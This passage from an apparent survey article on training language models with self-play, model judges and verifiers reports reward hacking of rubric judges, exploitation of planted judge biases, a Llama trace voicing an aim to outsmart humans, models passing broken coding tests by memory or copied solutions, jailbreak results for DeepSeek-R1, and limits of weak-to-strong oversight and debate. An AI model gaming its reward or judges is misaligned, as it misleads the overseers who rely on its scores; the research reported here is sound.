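| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero aims for half of the Solver's attempts to agree on an answer, though this target is often described as a 50% success rate. Suppose the most common answer, given in four of the eight attempts, is wrong, and only two attempts are right. R-Zero still gives the Challenger the full reward and trains the Solver to give the wrong answer. If an interpreter checked the answers instead, the solver would be rewarded for the two correct attempts, and the proposer would get a reward of 0.75.

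Aiming for divided votes also makes the answers less trustworthy, because questions that split the Solver's votes are often ones it can't answer reliably. A badly worded question with two reasonable readings could split the votes just as well as a hard one. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's voted answers, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third as the questions got harder. An interpreter's answers don't become less accurate as problems get harder, but it can't be used to judge whether a program is interesting or just a minor variation on earlier ones. Self-play with an interpreter is therefore more likely to fail by producing correct answers to pointless problems. Self-play with a vote can also teach the model false answers, which later votes then reinforce.

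R-Zero still improved its models over the few rounds tested. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 on general reasoning. People supplied no problems or answers for this training, but they designed the difficulty target, the vote and the repetition penalty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a little more human input. Its system, R-Few, gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and trains the Solver on medium-difficulty problems from human-written and model-generated sets.

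### Why self-play levels off

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested whether Absolute Zero expands what a model can solve. It measured pass@k on coding problems and AIME for code-specialized Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary RLVR, except that here the base models' lead at high *k* was not statistically significant. Self-play may preserve more of the base model's range, possibly because the problems keep changing.

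They also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions that the base model gives zero probability, but this argument rules out little in practice. The pass@k measurements are better evidence, though they cover only small models.

The proposer learned to write harder problems. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different points in training and had both the base model and the trained model attempt each question eight times. Questions from later in training had lower success rates and longer answers.

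Meanwhile, the model's choices became less varied, as measured by their entropy. Entropy fell more slowly when the researchers trained only the solver, presumably because training both roles puts more pressure on the same network. Less varied problems give the solver less to learn, and making them harder can't compensate if they are all hard in the same way.

Changing the difficulty target didn't help. When Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaked at 50% success, final accuracy was 2% lower and entropy barely changed. They conclude that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of its design. In the original Absolute Zero experiments, the smallest code model also seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it had practiced, while the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after 200 steps.

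### Bringing in documents

A model that gets all its ideas for problems from itself needs an outside source of new material. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a large collection of documents. One model acts as the challenger, reading a document and writing a problem based on it, and then as the solver. The answer comes from the document instead of a vote. They report average gains of 8.9% on mathematics and 9.8% on general reasoning, and call the documents a key ingredient.

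SPICE doesn't need people to write questions, but it does need documents that people have written and someone has collected. The documents also supply the answers, so they partly replace a verifier. The method can therefore be used where no program can check an answer, provided that the document is right and the model has read it correctly. *WIST* searches the open web for each subject instead of using a prepared collection, but the results then need cleaning.

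The best evidence for the value of documents comes from *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), a more ambitious system in which the model writes whole environments. Each environment is a Python program that presents a situation, responds to the model's actions over several turns, and sets the reward. One might be a word-guessing game with feedback after every guess, or a simulated database with tools for changing its records.

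Besides the environment, the model writes a hint that describes a useful approach without giving away the answer. The same model then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the designer earns

average score with the hint − average score without it

The hint doesn't raise the score on a task that is already easy or on one that is impossible. On a puzzle about audio settings, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. On another about optical fibers, it raised the score from 0 to 1. Absolute Zero's reward for that task would have been zero if every unaided attempt had failed, even though the model could solve it with the hint. The solver still can't learn from a group of unaided attempts that all fail, which may be why the difference in scores makes up only 40% of the designer's final reward. The other 60% depends on keeping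 the solver's success rate near 40% to 60%.

SPADE raised the largest model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and puzzles from 50.2% to 58.3%. Training the same 30-billion-parameter model on hand-built environments raised it to 53.0%. SPADE's gains came mainly from the puzzles and were only about one point on each of two AIME exams. Training on the hand-built environments lowered the model's AIME scores, which accounts for part of SPADE's lead.

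For this experiment, the designer drew on 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without them, the average reached only 53.5%, even though the designer could still consult a memory of its earlier environments. The environments became so repetitive that 100 of them had only as much variety as about four distinct ones, compared with 68 when the designer had documents. Late in the run without documents, the designer produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. It had presumably earned rewards for such mazes before, and it had no outside material to draw other ideas from.

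Documents alone were not enough. When the researchers left the designer untrained and also removed its memory, the environments stayed varied, but the solver ended at 40.5%, well below where it had started. Leaving the proposer untrained had lowered Absolute Zero's score by only 1.4 points. The effect may be larger in SPADE because its comparison removes both training and memory, but a poor designer may also do more harm when it writes the rules and rewards as well as the problem. For each version in SPADE's comparison, the researchers reported the saved model that scored best on the eight tests, so SPADE's averages are somewhat optimistic.

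People still made many of the important choices in SPADE. They selected the documents, wrote the prompts, set the target success rate and named six kinds of skill for the environments to train. When they used only two of the six, the average was 53.7%, so their choice of skills accounted for more than half of the gain. They also decided what to check before accepting an environment. For the games, the checks cover syntax and whether the program runs, so they can miss a game that rewards the wrong answer.

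### Checking answers with an optimization solver

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) return to exact checking, but in a narrower subject, in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their system, OPT-Zero, learns to turn a practical problem into equations and code that optimization software can solve. One such problem is how a baker can earn the most in six hours if a loaf takes one hour and earns $2, and a cake takes two hours and earns $3. The best plan is to bake six loaves, for $12.

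In OPT-Zero, the proposer writes the story, the equations and the code. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solves the equations to produce the reference answer. The solver gets only the story and has to write its own equations and code. Before the next round of practice, OPT-Zero drops the problems that the solver always or never solves, while Absolute Zero keeps them.

Gurobi can guarantee that its answer is right for the equations, but not that the equations match the story. If the equations limit the baker to four loaves and the story omits that limit, Gurobi's best plan is four loaves and one cake, for $11. A model that reads the story and correctly answers $12 would be marked wrong. Similarly, Lean can check a proof but not whether the formal statement matches the problem as written in words.

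OPT-Zero began with Qwen3-8B-Base and no training problems. It scored 90.3% over all the problems in six benchmarks, while StepORLM, a system trained on 50,000 examples prepared by experts and GPT-4o, scored 90.4%. StepORLM leads by 83.9% to 81.6% when each benchmark counts equally, and by 77.5% to 58.6% on a set of complex problems, so self-play hasn't made the prepared examples redundant. Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, since leaving it untrained lowered OPT-Zero's score over all problems to 84.3%.

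Jiang and colleagues list the human cost of their method as "None", but that covers only the training examples. People chose the class of problems and wrote a detailed reward for the proposer. This reward scores five features of a problem, including how many constraints matter and how closely they are connected, and the researchers found it worked better than a reward based on success rates. They also specified partial credit for the solver, and the score fell to 79.9% without it. The rewards therefore still depend on experts' knowledge of what makes a good optimization problem, even though experts no longer write the examples.

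### The "uh-oh moment"

Self-play also gives people less chance to see what a model is practicing. When Zhao and colleagues applied Absolute Zero to Llama-3.1-8B, the model occasionally wrote chains of thought that worried them. In the example they published, it described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say self-play still needs human oversight, but they did not study how to provide it.

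The trace is weak evidence that self-play gave the model a dangerous goal. A proposer gets more reward when the solver often fails, so talk of outsmarting machines could be a dramatic description of its task. Llama had also learned from a great deal of human writing, which includes stories about hostile machines. The researchers mention several concerning traces but don't say how many they examined, or how often the model wrote such things before self-play training. They also don't report that it acted on the stated aim. A useful test would compare thousands of traces from the same prompts before and after self-play, and include a model trained on human-selected problems. If such statements became more common only with self-play, that would be a stronger reason to blame the method.

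## What replaces the verifier when no program can check an answer?

Absolute Zero and OPT-Zero could mark answers exactly because their tasks were programs and equations. Most requests to language models have no such check. Two good essays on the same question may not share a single sentence, so a program can't grade one by matching it to the other. The quality of advice depends on who asked and what happens afterward, and the real test of a research plan is to carry it out. An informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, is either right or wrong, but it often has no final answer to compare. A model asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even could offer 3 + 5 = 8 and a few more examples, and someone would have to follow the argument to see that it doesn't prove the general claim.

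The older solution is a reward model trained on preferences, but DeepSeek's experience with R1 shows that this can go wrong. The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes a training run in which the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The DeepSeek-AI team calls this reward hacking. The helpfulness model wasn't meant to measure programming, so the result doesn't prove that the responses became less helpful, but anyone watching only the reward would have missed the drop in programming performance.

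### A model judge with a rubric

A rubric replaces the question "how good is this?" with a list of narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. A shortened version of the rubric might mark a response like this:

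| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 (essential) | No |
| Warns about overcorrection if it recommends the full amount | 0.9 (pitfall) | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 (optional) | Yes |

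The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

This response earns 1.3 / 3.9, or 0.33, although it recommends giving all 780 units at once. GRPO then compares that score with the scores of the other responses in its group. If most of those responses also got the formula wrong, the dangerous response would have a positive advantage, and training would make it more likely.

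Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up the weights. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics based on a reference answer, slightly above the 34.8% for physicians' own rubrics. A model can apparently take over writing rubrics, but it does better when it has an expert's answer to work from.

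GPT-4o-mini also marked the responses in the main comparison, so some of the improvement could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini marks highly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up from the same company, Scale AI, called *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same responses against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which a response had just started to get credit and counted how often all three stronger models rejected that credit.

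With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of the model's new rewards that all three stronger judges considered wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the response had only implied, or accepted text on the right topic that missed the specific point.

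A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can easily list the facts an answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might add. The judges are models and could have their own biases, but model judges tend to favor long answers, which makes their preference for the original model's shorter answers more convincing.

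Researchers usually can't know a judge's biases in advance, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a response's normal score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The combined reward then kept rising while the normal score leveled off or fell. On HealthBench, training without the bonus raised Qwen3-4B from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training was rewarding it from the start. A judge can therefore look reliable for hundreds of steps before the model starts exploiting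 its bias.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose one way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. While this gap is shrinking, the model is still learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked. The weak judge's reward didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

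### Making the task checkable

For mathematics, another option is to translate the problem into a formal language, such as Lean, in which a program can check proofs. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements and trained on those that Lean accepted. A bad translation does little harm during training, since AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

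At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems by hand because these translations had to be correct. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

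The method's main limitation is that little can be translated into a formal language. The two problems that neither system solved were in combinatorics, which is often awkward to express formally. Much current research relies on definitions that nobody has yet written in Lean, and no formal language would let a program prove that a piece of advice is good.

### Training a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Human experts first graded a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. DeepSeek then rewarded a grading model for matching those grades. But a grader can give the right grade for the wrong reason, for example by giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0 but citing an error that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore also trained the model in meta-verification,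 which means checking whether the errors in a grader's report are real. The grader's reward then depended on both its grade and its reasons.

The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. The proof's grade counts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment counts for 24%. A worthless proof can earn the model 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This rewards the model for finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

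As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek replaced the experts with more computation. The grader examined each proof many times, and meta-verification confirmed or rejected the errors the grader reported. Proofs with no confirmed errors were labeled correct, and in the last rounds of training people no longer graded any proofs. Using a lot of computation at test time, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

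The automatic labels, like a majority vote, can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. Meta-verification checks only the errors that the grader reports, so it can reject false ones but can't find any that the grader never reported. This limitation matters more for the research-level mathematics that DeepSeek hopes to reach than for competition problems, which have known solutions that people can compare with the model's proofs.

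### Taking the answer from ordinary text

Any written text can also supply answers. In reinforcement pre-training, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2025, a model gets the beginning of a text, reasons about what comes next, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the next token. If a web page says that 96 cookies shared among 16 people is 6 each, the model might see the text up to the 6 and have to work out the number. Ordinary pre-training also teaches a model to predict the next token, but without reasoning first.

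Researchers at Tencent extended this to whole passages. Their model predicts the next passage, and a second model decides whether the prediction means the same as the original, so nobody had to write questions or mark answers. Training Qwen3-4B-Base this way improved its score by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and by 8.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

The reward measures agreement with one author, who may be wrong. It also treats a different but equally good continuation as a failure, which matters far more for an essay than for a calculation. Comparing whole passages by meaning allows more variation, but it again requires a model as the judge, and training can exploit that judge's weaknesses.

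### Self-play on open-ended tasks

The self-play systems described earlier needed an interpreter, a vote or a document to supply an answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use none of these. A proposer writes a request, such as a letter to draft or a trip to plan, along with a hint for answering it well. SPADE also used hints, but it measured how much a hint raised the score, and here there is no score. G-Zero instead measures how much the hint changes the model's opinion of the answer it gave without it:

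δ = average over tokens of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request and hint)]

If a typical token's probability falls from 60% to 57% once the model has the hint, δ is about 0.05, close to the average in G-Zero's training data. The proposer gets a larger reward when δ is higher. The other model, called the generator, then learns to prefer answers it writes with the hint over those it writes without it.

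A high δ shows that the hint made a difference, but not that it improved the answer, since a misleading hint could also produce a high δ. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that answers written with a hint are usually better, which the experiments don't test directly. The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average score on tests of conversation, instruction-following and mathematics rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen model's score for general conversation, which is closest to what G-Zero trains, fell slightly.

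*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps a judge but trains it along with a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes tasks on which the solver gets low scores, and the solver learns to score higher. To avoid reinforcing the judge's mistakes, the researchers train it on pairs of answers ranked without using the judge. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, since only the solver has practiced answering, and that the solver does better when a task is split into parts and the partial answers are combined.

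The second assumption was wrong at first. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, it preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. So for three rounds, most of these pairs trained the judge to prefer the answer Claude considered worse. The other kind of pair was more reliable, although agreement fell from 87.9% to about 66% as the tasks got harder.

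J-Zero improved for all ten rounds, raising Qwen3-4B-Base from 9.58 to 20.81 on three open-ended benchmarks, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds at 12.66 and 10.89. But J-Zero's judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, already trained on a large collection of preferences, and R-Zero and G-Zero had no comparable judge. With that judge left unchanged, the model reached 16.37, so about 60% of the gain came from the original judge and 40% from training it further. The "zero data" in the paper's title doesn't count the preferences used to train the judge before self-play began.

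### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignore the answer altogether and reward the way the reasoning is organized. Their program sorts the sentences in a chain of thought into groups with similar meanings, which might correspond to planning, calculating or checking. It draws a link between two groups whenever a sentence from one directly follows a sentence from the other. The reward is

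reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

*C* measures how often the groups linked to a given group are also linked to each other, and *L* is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. Suppose a model plans, calculates, checks, and then stops. Planning and checking are not directly linked, so *C* is 0, *L* is 4/3, and the reward is 0.43. If the model returns to planning after checking, each group is linked to the other two, and the reward is 1.

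The idea comes from studies that found this kind of structure more often in successful reasoning. With PPO, SARL raised Qwen3-4B from 29.91 to 40.26 on WildBench, a set of requests from real users. That gain was 10.35 points when GPT-4o was the judge, but 4.93 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.36 with a newer Claude model. On mathematics, SARL improved Qwen3-4B about as much as training with true answers did, but it improved a small Llama model less than half as much.

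A completely wrong argument can earn the maximum reward if its steps are arranged in the right way. To check for this, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each AIME 2025 problem from the trained model and chose the one with the highest structure reward. The chosen answer was correct 60% of the time, compared with 42% for a random one, so structure seems to be related to correctness in mathematics. For the untrained model, the method picked a correct answer to every problem where at least one sampled answer was correct. That is surprising for a measure that ignores content, and it would be worth replicating. Running the same test on advice or essays would require first deciding which ones are good.

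### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

All the judges in these experiments were about as capable as the models they trained, or more so. Even GPT-4o-mini was weak only compared with the panel that checked it. If models surpass human experts, people and the models they trust will have to judge work they couldn't have produced.

OpenAI researchers tested a version of this problem in 2023 by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. They compared the results with the gap between the weak model's score and the score of a strong model trained on true labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% with true labels but 70% with the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. The strong model already knew much of what it needed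 for the tasks, so it didn't copy all of the mistakes in the labels. But models recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, which is the task closest to judging open-ended work.

Those labels were also fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and training favors those the judge overrates, so a weak judge's mistakes can do more harm. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment, training models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger models did not exploit the judge more than smaller ones. This is mildly encouraging, but none of the models was clearly more capable than the judge.

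Rubrics can help a weaker judge because someone who knows the subject, or a stronger model with a reference answer, has already worked out what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made judges of every size better at telling good medical answers from subtly altered ones, with the largest improvement for the smallest judges. But nobody can prepare a rubric this way for a question that has no known answer.

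Debate is meant to supply the expertise that a weaker judge lacks by having two strong models argue for opposing answers. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. However, these judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters. On these tasks, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

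Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger model widens. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 10 games out of 11. At that gap, they estimated that the overseer would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time when it had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in a program. These estimates come from simplified games, and the two tasks differ in many ways. One difference is that in a debate, a second strong model has an incentive to point out the flaw, whereas a judge reading code has to find it alone.

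## What work is still left to people?

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that the key to a model's reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. People still supply most of the questions and verifiers. They also decide what a model should refuse to do and which methods are acceptable, and R1-Zero's training covered neither.

### Building environments

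Training a model on math requires only questions and answers, but training it on office work also requires an environment where it can act. The environment might be a copy of Excel filled with sales data, and one task could be to make a table of revenue by region. A program then compares the table with a reference solution. Engineers build the software, and people who know the job write the tasks.

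Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments, for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. These figures are estimates from unnamed people in the industry, since developers rarely publish what they pay.

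The same article cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, more than twice the highest estimate for R1-Zero's training set. But $1 billion would still be small next to the cost of computing. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

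A calculation in Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* suggests why developers might pay so much for a task. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the attempts cost $480. Over five training runs the total is $2,400, so a cheap but useless task could waste more money on compute than it saves on the purchase price. Mechanize is a vendor, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also says that DeepSeek-R1 used groups of 64, but the actual number was 16. With 16 attempts the total would be $600, less than the price of many tasks.

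Much of the human work is getting the difficulty of tasks right. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If it never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so another person has to check by trying to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may move on to harder tasks. Interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One worried about contractors who secretly have language models write the tasks.

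Vendors say this business is growing quickly. Scale AI sells training data and environments to several large developers. One of its product heads told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover only one company, so they can't support the headline's claim about most AI training. A speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, also an industry source, says that experts are spending more and more time on environments and that in most fields only people can judge the best models' work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that developers outsource much of the environment building because copying existing websites is slow, routine engineering.

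### When the test is wrong

Paying experts to write and check tests does not guarantee that the tests are right. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model must change some code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Experts vetted the set in 2024, with three reviewing each of 1,699 candidate problems.

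OpenAI's new audit covered the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with. But those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark, which had already been vetted.

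The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails if it uses another name. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description had left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

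Such a test gives a model the wrong score on a benchmark, and if a developer uses it as a reward, it also changes the model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the diagram problem and five are correct, but only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65. The other four correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the three incorrect ones, so training makes four good solutions less likely. If no attempt uses the expected name, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

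A model can also pass these tests from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its chain of thought roughly which software version had introduced it. Rewarding that attempt would strengthen the model's recall of a particular project more than its ability to fix bugs.

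Tests that check too little reward incomplete solutions. If two of eight attempts are complete, four are incomplete but pass anyway, and two fail, all six passing attempts get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the incomplete solution twice as often as the complete one. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a faulty test passes the same incomplete solution every time, so its effect builds up.

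OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

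Both audits examined benchmarks, but developers build many coding environments for training in the same way, from real projects and their existing tests, as DeepSeek did for R1's bug-fixing problems. Training sets are also much larger than benchmarks, so it is harder to have six engineers read every task.

### What a correct answer leaves out

A test that grades answers correctly can still miss much of what people care about. If a model can't answer a four-option chemistry question, a guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, while "I don't know" never does. When two of eight attempts guess correctly, GRPO gives an honest "I don't know" an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong guess. It would treat a refusal the same way. R1-Zero's problems were all meant to be solved, so it could not learn from them which requests to decline.

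A reward based only on the result also doesn't depend on how the model achieved it. Two attempts to repair a program earn the same reward if both pass the tests, even if one opened an employee's private files to find a password. A developer could add a check that penalizes opening those files, but someone first has to decide that they are off limits.

The DeepSeek-AI team supplied some of this missing guidance for R1 with the safety reward model described earlier. That model scores both the chain of thought and the answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the answer.

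DeepSeek also runs a filter outside the model in its official service. After each exchange, the filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3, which checks the response against written standards. The system can then withdraw the response. One standard requires responses to comply with local laws and policies, and others cover profanity, medical advice and instructions for crimes. People had to choose these standards because a model can't learn them by practicing math problems. People also chose the keywords, and the filter doesn't send DeepSeek-V3 a dangerous request that contains none of them.

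To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, which gave 1,120 questions. It then combined them with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives these results, in percent:

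| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

The filter works well in these tests, but mostly by blocking answers. On the ordinary questions, the share of responses that were safe and answered the question fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so the filter must have blocked some good answers. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the team reports that its judgments matched people's on more than 95% of a sample.

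Without the filter, R1 has little resistance to jailbreaks. It gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time when jailbreaks were used, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. The team rates R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair for ordinary questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time, but not for jailbreaks. GPT-4o's results include any outside filter that OpenAI uses, so DeepSeek-V3 is the better comparison, and it also resisted jailbreaks far better than R1. The two DeepSeek models share a base model but differ in much of their later training, so the gap between them doesn't show that reinforcement learning for reasoning weakened R1's safety.

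R1's chain of thought can be unsafe even when its answer is safe. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0% for safety when the judge saw only its answers and 35.0% when the judge also saw its reasoning. The team found that R1 did especially badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so many of the failures were less alarming than they sound.

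These results matter more for R1 than for a model available only through its developer's service, because DeepSeek released R1's weights. Anyone can run it without the filter or train it further in ways that weaken its safety. The team advises developers to add a similar filter but can't make them do so.

### How much of this work can AI do?

Models already do some of this work. DeepSeek-V3 reviews R1's responses, and SPADE's model wrote whole environments, although people chose the documents, skills and checks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that a few hundred handwritten tasks are enough to test a model but far too few to train one. Developers therefore have good reason to automate more of the work. The change will probably be gradual, because a model that can't build a good environment alone can still help people build one.

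OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro compared AI and human reviewers. An automated screen first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. The biggest disagreement was over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A developer that relied on these agents to check training tasks could miss many of the tests that reward incomplete work. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the first screen had flagged, so OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks could be too low.

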